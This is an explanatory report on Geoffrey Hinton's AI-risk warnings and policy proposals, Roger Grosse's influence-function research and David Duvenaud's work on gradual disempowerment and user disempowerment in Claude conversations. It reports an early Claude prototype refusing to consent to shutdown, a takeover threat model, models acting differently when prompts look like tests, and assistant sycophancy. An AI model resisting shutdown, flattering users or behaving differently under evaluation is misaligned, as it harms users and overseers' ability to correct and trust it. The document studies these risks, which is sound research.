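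Hinton has also underestimated AI progress. He told the senators that ten years earlier nobody, including enthusiasts like him, would have predicted today's language models. This is a reason to distrust all his predicted dates, but not to think he is exaggerating, because the larger of his two errors was expecting too little.

Hinton's former students and colleagues disagree with one another about AI's risks. Ilya Sutskever has founded a company to develop safe superintelligence. Aidan Gomez, who worked with Hinton at Google as a young researcher and then co-founded Cohere, has said that debating human extinction distracts from nearer problems such as misinformation. Hinton told the committee that many of his former students expect massive unemployment within a few years, while he thinks it may take longer.

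### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested that people could live with AI more intelligent than themselves by building something like maternal instincts into it, so that it would want them to flourish even after it no longer needed them. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. The baby gets its way because evolution and society have made the mother care about it.

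The idea fits the rest of Hinton's argument because, if people can't keep control by force, their safety has to depend on what the system wants. A system that cares about people has a reason not to let anyone remove that care, just as most mothers would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children.

Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts describes the result he wants but no method for getting there. When a Canadian senator asked how a government might encourage such instincts in AI, Hinton answered, "We don't even know if it is possible." By his own reasoning, training by human ratings would not be enough, because a model could learn to act lovingly in order to score well. He has not said how anyone would distinguish this from real care. He also has not said whom the AI should care for. Mothers tend to put their own children first, so a world with one devoted AI for each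 country or company could be violent.

It is also unclear how much freedom humanity would have as the baby in Hinton's analogy, since even good mothers constantly overrule small children. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, said at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection is strong if the arrangement is permanent, because humanity in Hinton's analogy, unlike a real child, would not grow up. Hinton might answer that being looked after is better than being replaced.

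LeCun was surprisingly sympathetic to Hinton's proposal. He called it a simplified version of his own, in which engineers build fixed objectives and guardrails into a system, including empathy and submission to people. He and Hinton therefore disagree more about how hard it will be to make a safe machine than about what one would look like. Hinton told the senators that perhaps 1 per cent of AI researchers, or fewer, were working on the existential threat, and that Bengio had a quite different solution. Hinton wants governments to fund many approaches at once.

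### What he wants governments to do

Hinton calls himself "a complete amateur at policy". His most definite proposal is that companies should have to test their chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the tests and results. He told the Canadian committee that releasing a chatbot without extensive checks on whether it might encourage suicide ought to be a crime. Canada could not by itself impose such checks on American companies, he said, but it could join Europe, South Korea and others in demanding them, and the companies would not want to make a different product for each market.

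Hinton made a similar case in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a closed briefing that Bernie Sanders convened for senators of both parties. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra were also on the programme (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In a podcast interview reported in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said the briefing had left him slightly more hopeful about politics, but that the senators who attended were the ones already worried.

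Hinton told *The Atlantic* that a comparison between AI and medicines impressed the senators most. A drug company has to show a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it, and he thinks AI developers should have to satisfy independent evaluators in the same way. Ma also reports that Hinton answered the complaint that regulation would hold back progress by saying it should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

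The drug comparison is clearer about who must supply proof of safety than about what that proof would be. A drug trial measures known outcomes in patients, but no accepted test shows that a model will never try to evade control. Hinton told the Canadian committee that bias is easier to measure in AI than in people, because testers can freeze a model's weights, whereas people behave differently when they know they are being tested. This approach works less well for deception, because a frozen model can still respond differently when a prompt looks like a test.

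His deadlines also make more sense as a measure of his alarm than as dates after which regulation would be useless. In October he spoke of one or two years to prepare, and told *The Guardian* that people had "a couple of years to adapt". Yet in February he had compared forecasting during rapid progress to looking into fog, where you see clearly for a short distance and then not at all.

Hinton is more optimistic about international cooperation than many people who share his fears. He told the committee that governments will only pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they use them against each other. But no government wants AI to take over, he argued, just as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted nuclear war, so a country that learned how to prevent a takeover would gladly tell the others. His argument seems right about sharing a solution but less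 convincing about accepting delays while countries look for one, because each could still hope to gain by going faster than its rivals. On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures.

### The Hinton Lectures and the question of slowing down

Hinton now sees educating the public as his main job. He told the Canadian senators that energy companies got their way on climate change until voters understood it, and that politicians will resist technology companies only under similar pressure from voters. The AI Safety Foundation, a registered Canadian charity that promotes education and research on catastrophic risks from AI, helps him reach the public. It is a founding partner of the Hinton Lectures, along with the Global Risk Institute, and also runs an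 AI Safety Week and the CJF Hinton Award. The foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes them as a series that brings leading safety researchers to a general audience over three consecutive evenings.

Field mistakenly calls the November 2026 lectures inaugural. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, calls them the second annual series, and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had already lectured under the same name in Toronto in October 2024.

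Hinton hosted the 2026 series, and Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the lectures. Christiano opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thought many people would probably die during the takeover or soon after. His timetable is much shorter than Hinton's, but the two forecasts are compatible because Christiano's concerns a loss of control, not the death of everyone.

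Later that month Hinton spoke to Channel 4 News in Britain (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He welcomes Anthropic's openness about the dangers of its own technology but doubts its argument for continuing to develop it in case China gets there first. He also says people are putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

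Kennedy places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. Hinton's own statements are less clear. In February he had told Canadian senators, "I don't believe in slowing it down," because AI has too many good uses for a slowdown to be possible. In September he called the AI companies' support for a slowdown better than nothing but not good enough. Yet in October 2025 he had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. These positions are consistent if he wants today's AI to spread through hospitals and schools while companies hold off on building anything much more intelligent than people. But the same companies are working on both, using much the same methods.

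## The safety research of Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud came to AI safety from other areas of machine learning. Grosse had studied how neural networks learn and how to train them faster. Duvenaud had built probabilistic models, including networks that model a process in continuous time, which suits them to data recorded at irregular intervals.

Grosse was worried about AI safety early on and urged Hinton to take an interest in it. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, he wrote that people had made dangerous technologies before, but none that "deliberately pursued long-term goals" that might conflict with human ones. He thought machines smarter than people were likely within a few decades. In 2023 he was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, where he and two of his students worked out how to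 trace a large language model's answers back to its training data.

Duvenaud's papers turned toward safety in the same year, when he, Dami Choi and Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for an outside inspector to verify which data a developer had used to train a model. At Anthropic he worked mainly on evaluations, tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Both men contributed to the company's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which concluded that light precautions were enough for the Claude models of the time but probably would not be enough for long.

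### Tracing an answer to its training data

When someone asked an early prototype of Claude to consent to being shut down, it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. It may have been repeating a passage from its training data, imitating a fictional robot, or doing something closer to planning. We can't tell which from the response alone. Researchers could remove the suspect passages, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed, but a single training run already cost millions of dollars in 2023.

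An influence function estimates how a model would change if a training example were added or removed, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million.

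Write J(θ) for the average error, or loss, of a network with weights θ on its N training examples, and L(z, θ) for its loss on one example z. Now let z count for slightly more, by adding ε × L(z, θ) to J. At the new best weights the total gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The best weights shift as ε grows. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

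H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It measures the curvature of the training loss, or how fast the slope changes as the weights move. It remains to choose a quantity f to explain, and the 2023 paper used the log-probability that the model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive value means more of z would make the answer more likely. Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the estimated change in f is the influence divided by N.

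Suppose a network has two weights, with curvature H = diag(4, 1), a loss gradient on z of (−2, −1) and a gradient of f of (1, 1). Dividing each part of the loss gradient by its curvature gives (−0.5, −1). Flipping the signs gives the direction the weights move, (0.5, 1), and the dot product of that with the gradient of f is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Ignoring the curvature would give 2 + 1 = 3. The training loss curves sharply along the first weight, so moving it far would worsen the fit to the rest of the data, and z can shift it only a little.

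Curvature can also change which example ranks highest. A second example, with loss gradient (0, −2), has an influence of 2 with or without curvature, but accounting for curvature moves it from below z to above z.

### Making the curvature manageable

H has a row and a column for every weight. With 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, and the work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width. A second difficulty is that developers stop training a real network before it reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse.

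Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix, G, assumes that the network's outputs change linearly with the weights, and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss. The term λI adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. The drawback is that the scores now estimate the effect of a small local adjustment, which keeps the model close to its current weights and outputs, instead of the effect of full retraining.

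G is as large as H, and the way round that came from Grosse's earlier work. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, wanted to use curvature to take better steps during training, so they needed a cheap approximation to a matrix of this kind. Their method, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller block for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the value coming in through that weight multiplied by an error signal from the unit it feeds. K-FAC assumes that the incoming values and the error signals are independent, and the block becomes

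G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S.

A describes how the incoming values vary together, and S does the same for the error signals. ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block is a million by a million, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. A and S are each a thousand by a thousand, and inverting both takes about 2 × 10⁹.

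The 2023 paper used EK-FAC, a refinement that keeps the directions K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-weight language model, it was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster when there were several questions to answer. Ignoring curvature gave clearly worse estimates. Grosse (2023) said in a December talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that the team had first thought of the method as a naive baseline.

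They still needed a gradient for every passage they wanted to score. They compressed the questions' gradients, which let them handle about 50 questions in one pass over some 10 million passages. Those passages were a small part of the training data, so they probably missed some that mattered more than the ones they found.

### What the models had learned from

The team compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For the shutdown answer, the top passages in the smallest model only shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". In the largest model, the top passage came from a scene in the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* where the computer HAL seems lonely, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. The team also translated the question into Korean and Turkish. English passages that influenced the original had almost no influence on the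 translations in the smallest model, but much more in the largest.

Influence was concentrated in a small share of passages, but no single passage dominated. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the question. Scores were scaled to the effect of adding one copy of a passage to the training data. Few exceeded 0.1, which would raise the probability of an answer by only about a tenth, so the models don't seem to have been reciting their training data.

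Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing, including answers like the shutdown refusal, came from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. That is the most likely explanation for models of that size, but the scores can't prove it. They show which passages influenced an answer but not what the network does with those passages, and a model could in principle learn to plan from stories about planners. Imitation isn't necessarily harmless, because, as Grosse pointed out, anything a model writes can affect its later reasoning and actions.

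The method's best result was predicting a failure in language models that other researchers later confirmed. The team invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much training on various sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording the sentence made little difference, but putting the name first reduced the sentence's influence to that of the name alone, as if the model had learned nothing about the relation. Other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other, a failure now known as the reversal curse.

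These results are dated, and the models were much smaller than the largest ones even in 2023. The calculation also left out the attention layers, which carry information between words. More importantly, it covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers do most of their alignment work afterwards, in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* called extending the method to fine-tuning the more exciting next step.

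### Can the scores be trusted?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings tested. It gave three reasons: the curvature approximations were too rough, fine-tuning might not have settled at a minimum, and a change in a model's weights need not match a change in its behaviour. The last problem is the most serious because more accurate calculation won't fix it.

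Grosse's work in 2025 made more progress on the other two. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a Toronto-led paper with Grosse as last author, used EK-FAC to speed up a series of repeated corrections. This was more accurate than EK-FAC alone and traced behaviour to data significantly better. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), from a Cambridge team that included two people who have worked with Grosse, reached a similar conclusion. In small networks trained on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits, better approximations consistently gave better scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of how strong the curvature is in each direction, which EK-FAC corrects.

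A deeper problem with the theory was that training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different weights, see the examples in a different order and produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse, therefore studied how removing an example changes the whole spread of models that training might produce. In one small demonstration, removing a data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An ordinary influence score would not have shown this increase. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate a more computationally intensive method that follows an example's effect through the entire training run. This gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require a single best set of weights.

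According to MATS, Grosse's current projects there apply these tools to two puzzles about alignment. One is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. The other is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because the researchers know which data caused the bad behavior and can check whether the method finds it. Broad habits will probably be harder to trace, because if thousands of documents each contribute a little, deleting the most influential few may have no effect.

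*Concept Influence*, a competing approach published in 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, traces general behaviours instead of particular strings of text. Its approximations run more than 20 times as fast as gradient-based methods, with competitive results. If these results hold on the largest models, careful treatment of curvature may matter less than Grosse assumes in his research.

Duvenaud has studied the effect of training data by controlling what it includes. His 2026 language model talkie learned only from text written before 1931, so researchers can test it on later ideas knowing that the answers weren't in that text.

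### Gradual disempowerment

Most of Duvenaud's recent work is about society rather than the inside of a model. Hinton's takeover argument requires an AI system with a reason to seek control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others, argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system is hostile or has a reason to seek control, and even without a sudden jump in capability.

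The argument begins with why institutions serve people. They do so partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, institutions have to keep them reasonably content.

Suppose AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each can have good reasons to switch even if everyone dislikes the result.

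In the economy, people risk losing their income and with it their say over what gets produced. If wages are 60 per cent of a national income of 100, and AI triples that income but cuts the share of wages to 10 per cent, wages fall from 60 to 30 in a country three times as rich. There is enough money to compensate everyone, but whether they get it depends on the state.

The state, however, may also need its citizens less. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines for administration and policing has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. Some oil states already work rather like this, because oil revenue leaves them with little need for their citizens' consent. Norway doesn't, probably because it had a strong democracy before it had oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped create them, if they are strong when that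 dependence ends.

The third part is culture, where people have always made the stories, news and arguments that shape how others live, and have kept each other company. If AI supplies most of these, the ideas that spread will be the ones that suit AI systems and whoever runs them, which may not be good for people.

Each loss makes the others worse. People with little income can't pay for campaigns or newspapers, a state that doesn't need them has less reason to redistribute income, and a culture produced by machines may not prompt anyone to complain. Societies usually use one institution to repair another, for example by voting for a minimum wage, but that works badly when all of them are weakening at once.

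Aligned AI seems likely to help people defend their interests in the early stages, while they still have votes and wages to bargain with. It could explain a bill, expose a lie or organise a million voters more cheaply than any union. It seems less likely to help later, because good advice is no substitute for having something to withhold. It also matters whom the AI is aligned with, since an AI perfectly aligned with a landlord would not help the tenant.

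Owning shares in AI companies is another possible defence, since shareholders would grow rich without working. But many people own no shares, and those who do rely on courts and governments to protect their property. A state that doesn't need these people may have little reason to protect it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this paper, like similar scenarios, assumes AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because chip factories and data centres depend on stable states and working supply chains, and a public that is losing its livelihood might well vote to stop the process. Kulveit, Duvenaud and the others can answer that no single great advance is necessary, so a pause might come too late. But their argument still requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. Hinton's failed forecast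 about radiologists shows that a job can survive for years after a machine learns to do much of it.

The case is therefore strongest on incentives. It shows that nothing automatically keeps institutions serving people's interests once they can do without people, but it is much weaker on how soon that could happen or how hard it would be to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a risk that societies could still manage through better data, regulation and international coordination, though it warns that this would take a large effort.

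### Who's in charge of the conversation?

Some of that data now exists for individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team used automated, privacy-protecting methods to sort them, and kept three things apart:

- disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, values or actions;
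- actualised disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that this had happened;
- amplifying factors, such as a vulnerable user or one who treats Claude as an authority.

Claude sometimes reinforced a conspiracy theory, passed an absolute moral judgement on someone, or wrote a message that the user then sent to a partner word for word. Severe risks of this kind appeared in under 0.1 per cent of conversations. The severe risk of a distorted view of reality appeared in about 76 in 100,000, and signs of actual harm were rarer still. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one conversation in 300, but it does not necessarily mean that the user was disempowered.

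The rates were considerably higher when people asked about relationships and how to live, and minimal in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Even if programming carried no risk at all, leaving it out would raise the overall rate only from 76 to about 127 in 100,000 conversations. At the overall rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

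Most worryingly, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an earlier study that Duvenaud and Sharma worked on, found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, probably in part because human raters preferred it. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make this problem worse without meaning to. Disempowerment potential also increased over time, but a change in who uses Claude, or what they use it for, could explain this trend.

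It is harder to say what these findings mean for society. The main sample covers one week and one company's product, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the conversations. A transcript seldom shows what someone did next, or what they would have decided after talking to a friend instead. It also doesn't measure wages, votes or who owns the machines, which the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on. The study counts a conversation in which a programmer hands a week's work to Claude as low-risk, because nobody's beliefs or values are in danger, but conversations like this are the ones that matter for the economic half of Duvenaud's argument.
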